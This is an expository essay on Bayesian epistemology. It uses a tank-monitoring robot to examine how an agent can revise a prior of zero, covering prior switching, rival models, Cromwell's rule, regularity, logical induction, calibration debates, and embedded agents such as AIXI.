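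The procedure lets the robot abandon its zero prior only if the second prior has enough weight. With a weight of 0.01 on the second prior, the products would be 0.0099 for the zero prior and 0.0013 for the second, so the robot would reject its zero prior and then choose it again. Ortoleva requires that at least one available prior give each event a nonzero probability. This guarantees that the robot has a prior that allows leaks, but not that it will choose that prior after a run of "leak" readings.

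If the threshold is zero, the agent switches only after evidence that had probability zero under its current prior. Five "leak" readings don't qualify, because a stuck gauge could produce them. A high threshold can make the agent reject its prior too readily, because any specific long record is improbable. For a robot that is certain its tank is sound, 29 "no leak" readings in a row have a probability of 0.047. The robot would reject its prior because this is below the threshold of 0.05, even though no other record of that length is more probable. In this case the false alarm does no harm, because the robot selects the same prior again when it compares the products.

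Ortoleva derives the procedure from a set of axioms about an agent's preferences. The new axiom rules out a kind of circular reaction. Suppose that learning A would make the agent certain of B, learning B would make it certain of C, and learning C would make it certain of A. The agent must then have the same preferences after learning C as after learning A. An ordinary Bayesian meets this condition for events to which it gives nonzero probability, but so does an agent that switches priors in the way described. An agent that switches priors can be exploited through bets, though Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that the guaranteed losses are small if the switches are rare.

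### Waiting for a better rival

An improbable result may be just as improbable under every other theory, so an agent might prefer to give up its model only when it has a better one. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) studies an agent that uses one model and compares it with a rival. The agent updates and acts as an ordinary Bayesian within its current model, but switches to the rival if the Bayes factor in the rival's favour exceeds a fixed threshold. It may later switch back.

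Suppose the robot's current model has a leak prior of zero, and a rival model has a leak prior of 0.2 and the same beliefs about the gauge. The Bayes factor in favour of the rival is 9 after two "leak" readings and 14 after three. It then falls to 13 after five and 8 after ten, and eventually approaches 1, because a stuck gauge becomes the most probable explanation under both models. A robot with a threshold of 10 therefore switches models at the third reading, while one with a threshold of 20 never switches if every reading is "leak". If a "no leak" reading follows five "leak" readings, the Bayes factor jumps to about 1,300, because under the current model the five can then only be false alarms.

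Ba proves that an agent can keep a wrong model forever, even when the rival model is true. This can happen if the agent's beliefs exactly predict the results of its own actions and also make those actions look best. The rival model then has no advantage in the data the agent sees. Investors who are extremely pessimistic about the stock market stay out of it and learn nothing that might change their minds, whereas extreme optimists invest and gradually find out what the market is like. Ba also finds that overconfidence about one's own ability is more likely than underconfidence to survive competition from a rival model, which may help explain why it is more common.

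The agent will keep the wrong model against every rival only if its starting beliefs within that model are favourable. If those beliefs are too spread out, someone could construct a rival that would be certain to replace the model. This can't happen to a robot that is already almost sure that its gauge reads backwards, because it predicts the readings of a leaking tank as well as the true model does. If the robot has only just begun to consider a backwards gauge, it predicts badly for a while, and the rival has a chance to replace its model.

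An agent that considers an unlimited number of rival models may abandon the true one, because some rivals may fit the past data better by chance. Ba shows that the main results still hold if the agent considers a limited number of rivals and sets the threshold high enough for that number.

This procedure works for the robot with the zero prior if someone supplies a rival model that allows for leaks and the readings favour it strongly enough. The robot doesn't have to give the rival any probability beforehand, because it compares only how well the models predicted the data.

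### Checking a model without a rival

An agent can also compare its model directly with the data. Ba contrasts the switching agent with one studied by the economists Cho and Kasa, which always makes this comparison. Statisticians do it with *predictive checks*. They calculate the probability, under the model, of data at least as extreme as those observed, and treat a very small probability as a warning about the whole model.

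Arbital's *Strictly confused* describes a warning sign that a hypothesis is wrong: it predicts the data worse than we would expect if it were true. If a coin that supposedly lands heads 90% of the time produces a random-looking mixture of heads and tails, we can see that something is wrong without having thought of a fair coin. Seven heads in a row from a supposedly fair coin don't give this warning, because a fair coin gives every sequence of seven tosses the same probability, 1/128. The fair-coin hypothesis does badly only in comparison with a rival, such as a coin that always lands heads.

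This distinction helps with the 29 "no leak" readings. The robot can score each reading by the natural logarithm of its probability under the model. If it is certain that the tank is sound and the gauge works, it expects an average score of −0.33 per reading, or −9.4 for 29 readings. The 29 "no leak" readings score −3.1, which is better than expected, so the robot has no reason for alarm. Five "leak" readings would score −11.5, well below the expected −1.6.

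That robot, however, does not allow for a stuck gauge. If it does, the probability of five "leak" readings on a sound tank is

0.99 × 0.1⁵ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.010

which is a thousand times higher. Both robots in this table have a leak prior of zero.

| "Leak" readings | Probability if the gauge must be working | Probability if the gauge may be stuck |
|---|---|---|
| The first five | 0.00001 | 0.010 |
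| The first ten | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.010 |
| Five more, after updating on the first five | 0.00001 | 0.999 |

The stuck-gauge hypothesis can therefore hide the conflict between the readings and the zero prior. The probability of an unbroken run of "leak" readings never falls below 0.01, so a check with a threshold of 0.001 will never give a warning. Comparing the run's total score with the score expected under the model doesn't avoid this, because the run's score levels off at −4.6 while the expected score keeps falling with more readings. From the fifteenth reading on, the run scores better than expected. If the robot checks its model only after updating on the first five readings, it finds no conflict, because by then it expects "leak" every time.

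A check can miss the conflict between the robot's original model and the data even when the gauge is plainly not stuck. Suppose 18 of the first 20 readings are "leak". The two "no leak" readings rule out a stuck gauge. But the original model's probability of *at least* 18 "leak" readings is still 0.01, because a stuck gauge would produce 20. Its probability of exactly 18 is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, compared with 0.28 for two, the most probable number. So the result depends on which feature of the data the robot checks.

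A warning doesn't correct the robot's belief, because it doesn't supply a new prior or even show that the prior for leaks is at fault. The builders might respond by adding to the robot's model the possibility that the gauge reads backwards, which would make the readings unsurprising but leave the prior probability of a leak at zero.

### Giving up a certainty and learning again

If the robot decides to revise the zero probability, it must give up something it is certain of. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that this can be reasonable. He distinguished infallibility from incorrigibility, and thought that many writers, including Charles Peirce, had overlooked the difference (Olsson and Hansson, 2010, *Infallibility and Incorrigibility*). An agent treats a belief as infallible if it sees no serious possibility that the belief is false. The belief is incorrigible only if the agent could never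 have a good reason to give it up. On Levi's view, the robot can be certain today that the tank is sound and still have reason to stop being certain tomorrow.

This kind of revision takes two steps. The robot first gives up its certainty by raising its prior for a leak from zero to some positive number, then conditions the new prior on its stored readings. The second step is routine, but the first requires a choice, because the old prior does not determine the new number. After five "leak" readings, a new prior of 0.01 gives a leak probability of 0.375, while 0.2 gives 0.94 and 0.5 gives 0.98.

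It is also hard to see what reason the robot could have for the first step. Levi (2016), in *How infallible but corrigible full belief is possible*, says that inquirers should change their beliefs for good reasons, which depend on what they are trying to find out. They want to gain valuable information and avoid error. But a robot that is certain the tank is sound sees no risk of error in continuing to think so. It expects that giving up the belief would lose true information and provide no protection from mistakes. This is close to the difficulty with accuracy, where a robot with a prior of zero also expected to gain nothing from a change.

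A contradiction would give an agent a reason to revise its prior. If a robot is certain that the tank is sound and that gauges never err, it can't keep both beliefs after a "leak" reading. Conditionalization gives it no posterior, because it had assigned that reading probability 0. Some theories address this by treating conditional probabilities as basic, so that P(H | E) can have a value even when P(E) is 0. Ortoleva mentions two well-known approaches to probability-0 events, Roger Myerson's conditional probability systems and the lexicographic beliefs of Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel.

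An agent with lexicographic beliefs has an ordered list of probability functions. It relies mainly on the first, and turns to a later one when the earlier ones assigned its evidence probability zero. The robot's first function might make it certain of both beliefs, and its second might be the original prior, which gives a leak a probability of 0.01 and allows for the gauge to err or stick. One "leak" reading would then raise its probability of a leak from zero to 0.077.

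A robot whose only certainty is that the tank is sound never reaches the second function on its list. It allows for false alarms and stuck gauges, so it gives no series of readings from one gauge a probability of zero. The robot with two false certainties therefore needs only one reading to give up its certainty that there is no leak, while the robot with a more realistic view of its gauge keeps that certainty. Ortoleva's procedure can help here if its threshold is above zero, because it then also responds to evidence that is merely improbable.

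### Going back to an earlier prior

A new prior is easier to find if the agent was not always certain. Suppose the robot began with a prior of 0.01 that the tank leaks. An inspector then certified the tank, and the robot recorded "the tank is sound" as evidence, reducing its probability of a leak to zero. If the robot later learns that the inspector had looked at the tank next door, conditionalizing on this leaves the probability at zero.

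Under *ur-prior conditionalization*, the robot instead recalculates all its beliefs from its ur-prior. If it no longer counts "the tank is sound" as evidence, it can replace that entry with its actual observation, that an inspector issued a certificate. The certificate was for the wrong tank, so it has no bearing on this one. Starting from its ur-prior of 0.01, the robot conditions on the five "leak" readings and reaches 0.375. Meacham lists error correction, loss of evidence and the problem of new theories among the complaints about conditionalization that have led philosophers to suggest rules of this kind.

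This works only if the robot keeps its ur-prior and a full record of its evidence. A robot that stores only its latest posterior can't recompute its beliefs from the start. The robot must also decide which entries still count as evidence, and the rule doesn't specify how. As long as "the tank is sound" stays in the record, conditioning on the news about the inspector leaves the robot certain that the tank is sound.

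An agent could treat self-doubt like forgetting. If the robot forgot the inspector's certificate, its evidence would no longer include the certificate, and the rule would return the robot to 0.375. A robot that remembers the certificate but doubts its own interpretation of it could set the certificate aside as if forgotten.

If the pilot who may have hypoxia conditions her ur-prior on both the dials and the warning, she will be 95% confident that she has enough fuel. To get back to 50%, she has to reason as though she had never seen the dials. This means giving up good evidence, since she has in fact read them correctly. She should keep a note of the readings so she can use them if ground control later tells her that her oxygen was normal all along.

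None of this helps a robot whose ur-prior assigns zero probability to a leak. The probability remains zero whatever evidence the robot sets aside. Even if the ur-prior represents standards that the robot could change, ur-prior conditionalization does not specify how to change them.

### Repairs while the system is running

Faulty priors are a practical problem in distributed systems, where many programs or machines work together by exchanging messages. Designers build assumptions about what can happen into these systems. If an assumption turns out to be wrong, they usually correct the design and restart the affected parts, which becomes very expensive as systems grow. In *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery*, Cignarale and Kuznets (2023) propose that agents in the system should be able to revise such assumptions themselves.

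Each of their agents considers a set of possible worlds, without using probabilities, and believes whatever is true in all of them. A built-in assumption excludes some worlds from the start, much as a prior of zero does. Evidence then removes more. If none is left, the agent's beliefs are inconsistent. It believes every claim and its denial, so it can't decide what to do. A fault-tolerant system often responds by treating the agent or one of its partners as completely unreliable.

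In Cignarale and Kuznets's procedure, the agent instead builds a new set of worlds to replace the empty one. It makes a *trial model* of how things might really be and a *backup model* of how the other agents see them. It then applies the evidence again and checks whether any worlds remain.

In one puzzle, two people, *a* and *b*, each receive a natural number and know that the numbers are consecutive. *a* receives 1 and *b* receives 2. Neither knows that they learned different definitions at school, where *a* was taught that the natural numbers start at 1 and *b* that they start at 0. *a* immediately announces that he knows *b*'s number, since it can only be 2. This seems impossible to *b*. She knows that he must have 1 or 3, but with 1 he should be unsure whether she has 0 or 2, and with 3 he should be unsure whether she has 2 or 4. She then realises that *a* may not count 0 as a natural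 number, which would explain his announcement and allow her to work out that he has 1.

She could have guessed wrong. If she had supposed that *a* also counts negative numbers, his announcement would still have been impossible and she would have had to try again. Cignarale and Kuznets suggest that an agent keep several complete models ready, or weaken one assumption at a time while avoiding versions that have already failed. The announcement that caused the contradiction should also be true in at least one world of the new model. But they don't think an algorithm can always find the faulty assumption, because of the same Duhem-Quine problem that makes a surprising experiment hard to interpret. An agent could instead rank all its possible repairs in advance, which is similar to Ortoleva's prior over priors. Cignarale and Kuznets consider this less suitable for self-correcting systems, because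 the designers would have to foresee every repair.

In another example, three children who have been playing in the mud can see each other's foreheads but not their own. From long experience, they all assume that at least two of them are muddy. Today only one child, *a*, is muddy. She sees two clean foreheads, which contradicts the assumption, so she weakens it to "at least one of us is muddy" and correctly concludes that she is muddy. The other two each see one muddy forehead and one clean one, and wrongly conclude that they are muddy themselves. Their conclusion is consistent with what they see, so they have no reason to revise the assumption.

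They discover the mistake only when their father asks who knows whether they are muddy and all three step forward. Neither *b* nor *c* can explain why the other stepped forward. Both revise the assumption and work out that only *a* is muddy. But each of the three now thinks the other two have inconsistent beliefs and no longer trusts their reasoning.

If all three children are clean, the repairs go wrong and nobody can detect it. Each child sees two clean foreheads, weakens the assumption to "at least one", and decides that she must be the muddy one. All three step forward, as each expected. Each also concludes that seeing all three step forward must have left the other two with inconsistent beliefs. Cignarale and Kuznets point out that no communication can then correct the mistake.

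The robot with a prior of zero for a leak is in the same position as *b* and *c* before their father's question. It can explain the readings by a stuck gauge, so it always has a possible world left and no reason to start a repair of its beliefs. If it were also certain that gauges never err, a "leak" reading would rule out every world it considers possible. It would then have to guess whether to give up its belief about the tank or its belief about the gauge.

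### What each procedure takes for granted

All these procedures need some input that they do not themselves supply or correct.

| Procedure | When it frees the robot with a leak prior of zero | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Divide a catch-all | If nobody had put "leak" on the robot's list of hypotheses | That someone thinks of the right theory and gives it a sensible prior |
| Switch priors after a surprise | If the readings fall below the threshold and a prior that allows leaks then wins | The threshold and the weights in the prior over priors |
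| Switch to a rival model | If a rival that allows leaks predicts the readings much better | The rival, the threshold, and actions that produce useful data |
| Check predictions | Never by itself | The feature of the data to check and the level that counts as a warning |
| Give up a certainty and learn again | If the robot gives up its belief that the tank is sound | A reason to give up that belief, and the probability that replaces it |
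| Condition on evidence of probability zero | If the robot considered the readings impossible and its fallback allows leaks | The fallback probabilities |
| Return to an ur-prior | If the zero came from evidence that the robot can set aside | The ur-prior, the stored evidence, and a decision about which entries to keep |
| Repair assumptions during operation | If the robot runs out of possible worlds and revises the right assumption | That the error leads to a contradiction, and that the robot guesses well |

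## Whether a prior can be free of certainties

The robot with a leak prior of zero needed a special procedure to change it. If its builders had set the prior to one in a million instead, conditionalization would have been enough. The remedy of never giving anything a prior of 0 or 1 works well for leaks, but an agent that applies it to everything runs into trouble with logic, infinite sets of possibilities and facts about itself.

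### Cromwell's rule and infinite odds

Cromwell's rule reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken" (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016, *Logical Induction*). The tank robot gives up almost nothing by following the rule. If the tank is sound, a leak prior of one in a million gives a Brier penalty of one in a trillion, and if the tank leaks, the robot can still learn that from evidence.

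Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*. He compares certainty to infinity, which is not an integer even though one can count towards it forever. The comparison is easier to see if we write probabilities as odds, P / (1 − P). A probability of 0.5 becomes odds of 1, 0.9 becomes 9, and 1 becomes infinity. Taking logarithms turns Bayesian updating into addition:

log odds in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

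On this scale, the distance between two degrees of belief is the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other. Moving from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes 10 decibels of evidence, a Bayes factor of 10, while moving from 0.502 to 0.503 takes only about 0.02 decibels, even though the change in probability is larger. Certainty is infinitely far away, so only infinitely strong evidence could justify it.

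If the tank robot knows that its gauge is working, each "leak" reading adds 9.5 decibels to the log odds of a leak.

| Prior probability of a leak | Log odds in decibels | "Leak" readings in a row needed to pass 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −6 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −20 | 3 |
| One in a million | −60 | 7 |
| One in a trillion | −120 | 13 |
| 0 | minus infinity | No number is enough |

The table is a good reason to keep zeros out of the robot's prior, but a weaker reason to remove 0 and 1 from the mathematics, because the probability rules need them. "The tank leaks or it does not" must get probability 1, and "the tank leaks and does not leak" must get 0. A robot that gave the first statement only 0.98 would sell a ticket for $98 that pays $100 whatever happens.

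Yudkowsky concedes that theorists would have to rederive the theorems that rely on probabilities summing to 1, but he argues that real lists of outcomes are never complete. A die might land on its edge, or a meteor might hit it, so nobody should be infinitely certain that it will show a number from 1 to 6. One could add a single symbol to cover all the possibilities one hasn't considered, and the total would then be another symbol, standing for infinite certainty. He would prefer a theory that needs no such symbols, but he doesn't supply one.

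This reply works for the claim that the die will show a number from 1 to 6, which is empirical, but not for "A or not A", which leaves out no possibility. The tank robot's model also contains an empirical claim. The probabilities of its four states of the world sum to 1, so the robot is certain that its gauge either works as described or always reads "leak". Logic doesn't guarantee this, because the gauge might read backwards. The robot could follow Cromwell's rule about leaks and still break it by giving other gauge faults zero probability. Adding a catch-all hypothesis would complete the list of states.

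Yudkowsky would not give probability 1 even to a mathematical statement such as "53 is prime", which Cromwell's rule exempts. His caution has some merit, because people do make mistakes in arithmetic. But an agent that is less than certain of its own arithmetic must depart from the standard probability rules.

### Certainty from observation

An agent whose prior obeys Cromwell's rule breaks the rule as soon as it conditionalizes on evidence E, because P(E | E) = 1. Before the evening's reading, the tank robot gave a "leak" reading a probability of 0.117, or −8.8 decibels. Afterwards, its log odds that the gauge read "leak" were infinite, but a glance at a display is not infinitely strong evidence, because the robot might have misread it.

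An agent can avoid this certainty by using Jeffrey's rule when it is unsure of a reading. If it prefers to conditionalize, it can record a weaker claim, such as "the camera image looked like the word 'leak'". It will then be certain of less and can revise its belief about the display.

### More possibilities than probabilities

*Regularity* requires a prior to assign every possibility a probability above zero. A prior can do this for an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities by assigning 1/2 to the first, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on. But some sets of possibilities are too large to list, even in an infinite list, and for those regularity is impossible if probabilities are real numbers.

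Suppose the robot doesn't know what share of its gauge's readings will be "leak" in the long run. The share could be any number from 0 to 1. At most two of these numbers can have a probability of 1/2 or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. For the same reason, at most n can have a probability of 1/n or more, for any whole number n. Every probability above zero is at least 1/n for some n, so the robot could list every share that has a positive probability: first those with at least 1/2, then those with at least 1/3, and so on. Georg Cantor proved that no list, even an endless one, contains every number from 0 to 1, so some shares are missing from the robot's list, and all of those have probability zero.

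The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued against regularity with cases such as an infinitely thin dart that must land on some exact point. An agent that gives most of the points zero probability does not seem irrational, even though the dart can land on any of them.

Defenders of regularity can reply that an agent could give each point the same *infinitesimal* probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. This helps if the agent learns that the dart hit one of two particular points. It can divide one infinitesimal by the sum of two and get 1/2 for each point, whereas probabilities of zero would give it no answer.

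Infinitesimal priors face several objections. Multiplying an infinitesimal by 9 gives another infinitesimal, so a robot that gave a leak an infinitesimal prior would satisfy regularity, but no finite number of "leak" readings from its gauge would raise that prior to an ordinary probability. Timothy Williamson argues that some possible events must have probability zero. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. The probability that every toss lands heads must be half the probability that every toss from the second onwards lands heads. But both events are endless runs of heads from the same coin, so they should be equally probable, and the only number equal to half of itself is zero. (A defender can deny that the two are equally probable, since the second run is part of the first.) Hájek adds that for any fixed range of probability values, even one that includes infinitesimals, some sets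 of possibilities are too large for every member to get a probability above zero.

An agent that only wants to learn may not need regularity. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, explains a result that David Freedman proved in 1963 for repeated independent trials with a finite number of possible outcomes. The agent's beliefs will almost surely converge to the true chances if its prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of them, however small, even if it gives the exact chances probability zero.

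For example, a robot that spreads its prior evenly over the possible shares gives zero probability to a share of exactly 0.9, but 0.02 to the range from 0.89 to 0.91. After 90 "leak" readings in 100, the probability of that range is about 0.26. After 900 in 1,000 it is about 0.7, and after 9,000 in 10,000 it is over 0.99. The robot could not have learned this if its prior had given zero to the whole range from 0.8 to 1, but its builders can easily avoid such a zero.

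### Mathematics and the agent's own program

Cromwell's rule exempts logic because the rules of probability require certainty there, even about facts that are hard to work out. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If it is a 7, then every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. No real reasoner can be that sure without calculating the digit.

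A program's output is also a mathematical fact. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a Bayesian agent which knows its own source code should therefore know its action before it chooses. Suppose such an agent can take $5 or $10 and is certain that it will take the $5. To calculate the value of taking the $10, it has to condition on an event of probability zero, which means dividing by zero.

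A little uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the agent is nearly certain that it will go left, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It can then work out the value of going right, but it expects going right to end badly because it assumes it would be damaged in that case. It might go left every time for that reason alone.

One participant in an online discussion proposed assigning probability 1, as a stopgap, to facts about an agent's own algorithm and the current contents of its memory. Nobody in the discussion knew how a Bayesian agent could function if it had to doubt these facts and its own arithmetic. An agent can be certain of its current probabilities and still change them when it sees new evidence. Suppose an agent has a uniform prior over the possible biases of a coin and is certain that its own probability for heads is 0.5. If the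 first toss lands heads, that probability rises to 0.67. After a million tosses, half of them heads, the agent is again certain that its probability is 0.5, but one more head raises it by only about 0.0000005 because the agent has already learned so much about the coin.

The stopgap also allows damaged memory to be repaired. The tank robot could be certain that a memory cell holds a zero and still doubt that its designers put the zero there.

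However, an agent that knows its own probabilities exactly runs into a contradiction. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the agent assigns it less than 30%, the statement is true, so the agent should assign it 100%. If the agent assigns it 30% or more, the statement is false, so the agent should assign it 0%.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way out. For any statement φ and any numbers a and b,

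if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1

where P("φ") is the agent's probability for φ as the agent itself describes it. The agent can be certain that its probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or within any narrower range around the true figure, but it can't be certain of the exact value. It answers the puzzle by giving the statement almost exactly 30%. It thinks there is about a 30% chance that its probability is a hair under 0.3, which would make the statement true, and a 70% chance that it is a hair over.

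This leaves the agent certain about itself, as the stopgap did, but only to almost exact precision. A participant in the discussion below the post compared this to programming, where nobody should rely on two decimal numbers being exactly equal. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them. Such probabilities also don't guarantee sensible choices. Another participant described an agent that satisfied Christiano's conditions but chose a certain 5 over an option worth 9 on average, because the conditions did too little to restrict its beliefs about actions it was sure not to take.

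Garrabrant and colleagues instead describe a reasoner that doesn't have to be certain of a theorem before it sees a proof. They treat its probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 0.5. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and the reasoner sets new prices each day. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy can be computed efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

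"Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor is *non-dogmatic*. If a statement can't be proved or disproved from the axioms, its probability doesn't approach 0 or 1, however long the reasoner thinks. Suppose a trader has $1 to spend on shares in the statement, priced at its probability. The trader spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price kept falling towards zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for that dollar. No proof could ever show the shares to be worthless, so the trader's possible winnings would be unlimited. A logical inductor has to keep the price high enough to prevent this.

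Yet a logical inductor can break Cromwell's rule on any particular day. Someone could set all its probabilities to zero on the 23rd day, and it would still be a logical inductor as long as its probabilities on nearly all other days stayed the same. An agent that got each day's beliefs by conditionalizing the previous day's could never recover from such a mistake. A logical inductor doesn't update this way, so it can give a claim probability zero one day and a positive probability the next.

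*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that non-dogmatism also lets a reasoner condition its beliefs on a sentence that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Conditioning on a sentence is a problem if the reasoner has given it probability zero. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if a logical inductor assumes no axioms of arithmetic and is then conditioned on the standard ones, the result is a logical inductor for arithmetic. The reasoner therefore need not start out certain of arithmetic, although it still starts out certain of the rules of logic.

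The guarantees hold only in the limit, or come with poor bounds on how long they take to hold. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and it doesn't make decisions. The tank robot couldn't use the algorithm to decide tonight how far to trust its multiplication.

### Certain of success in the long run

A forecaster is *well calibrated* if things happen as often as it says they will, so that rain falls on about 30% of the days when it gives rain a probability of 0.3. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster that learns each outcome before its next forecast must give probability 1 to being well calibrated in the long run. Whatever has happened so far, it expects its forecasts to be neither too high nor too low on average, so it expects the errors to cancel out.

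This certainty can be badly wrong. The robot that wrongly ruled out a leak, and allowed only for a working or a stuck gauge, ended up giving a "leak" reading a probability of 0.1 when about nine in ten readings were "leak". It was certain at the start that its forecasts would be well calibrated, and after 10,000 readings it would still be certain of this for its future forecasts.

A better prior makes such failures less likely but can't rule them all out. A gauge could be rigged to read "leak" whenever the robot gives that reading a probability below 0.5, and "no leak" otherwise. The robot would then never give the actual reading a probability above 0.5, so it would give the first n readings together at most 0.5ⁿ and the whole infinite sequence zero. For every coherent forecaster, there is a sequence like this that would make its forecasts fail, and the forecaster is certain that the sequence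 won't occur.

Belot's *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) argues that every Bayesian forecaster typically fails to be calibrated, in a mathematical sense of "typically". Belot grants that this needn't trouble a practical statistician, since long-run calibration is remote from practical questions, but he objects to Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" means pride), he makes the same complaint about Bayesians' certainty that they will reach the truth.

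His example is a sequence of zeros and ones that the agent sees one digit at a time. The agent has to work out whether the digits are the binary expansion of a rational number, which they are if they eventually repeat the same block forever. No finite run of digits can settle this. An agent is open-minded if, whatever it has seen so far, some further digits would make it more than 50% confident that the number is rational and others would make it less than 50% confident. If two players take turns adding as many digits as they like, the second can push an open-minded agent's confidence above 50% on one turn and below it on the next, whatever the first player adds. The agent then never settles on an answer.

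Mathematicians can use such games to define what is typical. A set of sequences is negligibly small if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it, and a property is typical if it holds for every sequence outside some negligibly small set. On this definition, the open-minded agent typically fails to reach the truth, yet it gives probability 1 to reaching it. Belot objects that Bayesian rationality requires this arrogance, even for a task designed to make failure typical. He also points out that every prior over a suitable uncountable set of hypotheses gives probability zero to some set whose complement is negligibly small, so every prior has a strong bias that no evidence can correct.

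An agent is allowed to doubt that it will succeed when the evidence can't distinguish between the hypotheses. For instance, no series of tosses will reveal whether a coin is a nickel or a dime. Similarly, the tank robot can't determine from the readings of a single gauge whether it has a leak or a backwards gauge.

Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 that certainty of convergence in the limit looks much less arrogant when one considers large but finite amounts of evidence. The robot with an even prior over the long-run share of "leak" readings is certain that its estimate will converge to the true share, if the readings are independent and the share is fixed. But it expects a typical error of about 0.04 after 100 readings and 0.004 after 10,000, and it is not certain at any particular time that it has found the answer.

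*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, by Jessi Cisewski and colleagues, rejects Belot's standard because it requires extreme opinions. In the game with digits, the second player can always add enough ones to bring their share above 99%, and later enough zeros to bring it below 1%. The share of ones in a typical sequence therefore never settles near one value, and an agent that expected typical sequences would have to be certain in advance that it won't. Cisewski and colleagues suggest judging modesty by whether agents who disagree would let shared new evidence resolve their dispute, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem describes.

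Adam Elga (2016) replies that the agent's certainty depends on *countable additivity*, the rule that, for an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians reject this rule, and they can allow an agent to doubt that it will reach the truth.

For example, suppose a tank is equally likely to be sound or to have a slow fault. If it is sound, its gauge will never read "leak". If it has the fault, the gauge will read "leak" for the first time on some future day, but the agent gives each particular day probability zero. Countable additivity forbids this, because the probabilities of the days must sum to 1 and the zeros sum to 0. Without that rule, any finite number of days without a "leak" reading is as probable with the fault as without it, so if the tank is sound, the agent's probability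 of a fault stays at 0.5 forever. The agent knows this from the start, so it is only 50% confident of ever learning the truth.

Ruobin Gong and colleagues answer that the credences Elga calls modest can be *deceptive*, meaning that they lead the agent to certainty in something false. Suppose the tank has one of two faults. Under the first, the probability that the first "leak" reading comes on any particular day is again zero. Under the second, it comes on day n with probability 0.5ⁿ. Whichever day it comes, that day had a positive probability only under the second fault, so the agent becomes certain of the second fault even if the first is the true one, and it could have predicted this before the first day. This is worse than the certainty of success that the agent avoided by having modest credences. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*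 (2026) continues the debate about what convergence requires.

### An agent outside its world

A prior can also contain certainties about what kind of thing the agent is. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed AIXI as a model of an ideal agent. Its set of hypotheses is very broad and includes every environment that a computer program could produce. AIXI gives simpler programs more weight, updates by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

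But AIXI is uncomputable, so no computable environment contains it. Demski and Garrabrant call it "dualistic" because it sends actions into the world and receives observations from it, but is not part of it. AIXI therefore has no hypothesis in which its own reasoning process is part of the world. The tank robot could consider that a cosmic ray might hit its memory cell, but AIXI has no equivalent way to think about itself.

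This has a limited effect on prediction, because AIXI's total log score can fall only a limited amount behind that of any program it considers, just as the robot with a small prior for a backwards gauge could fall only so far behind the observer. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that AIXI doesn't necessarily assume the world is computable, since it predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor whatever the world is like. But the known results about its actions rely on the true environment being among its hypotheses. Otherwise, a Bayesian agent's probabilities may swing forever or be badly calibrated, and its estimates of hidden causes may be wrong.

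Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher interviewed on the podcast AXRP, makes a related criticism of all practical Bayesian agents. An agent can only work with hypotheses simple enough for it to compute, so it gives probability 1 to the world being that simple. This is immediately a problem for an agent that thinks about itself, because it must be more complex than any hypothesis it can handle.

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* to deal with this. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. A hypothesis about an endless string of bits might specify that every second bit is zero and leave the others open, since they could follow a pattern too complex for any computer. In the tank example, a hypothesis might put the chance of a "leak" reading between 0.8 and 0.95 each time, without assuming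 that the chance is constant. The agent no longer needs a false certainty about everything its hypotheses leave out, but it still needs a prior over these sets, and it learns a regularity only if one of the sets describes it.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter (2025), drop AIXI's assumption that the agent is separate from its environment. Their agents hold beliefs about universes that contain both the agent and its surroundings, so they predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can be uncertain about itself, and its actions can give it evidence about the world. For example, if it meets an agent built from the same model, its own choice to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too.

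To make this consistent, the agents need hypotheses about universes containing agents like themselves that predict one another. Ordinary programs that simulated one another would loop forever. Meulemans and colleagues therefore use *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. The oracles let them build a prior that covers all computable universes as well as universes containing such agents.

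Their agents no longer have to be certain that they are outside the world. But the proof that their predictions converge on the truth still requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent's hypotheses must include the actual universe. The construction guarantees this for the class of universes it covers. An agent in a universe outside that class would have a misspecified model, like a robot whose builders never considered that a gauge might read backwards.

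### Which certainties an agent can avoid

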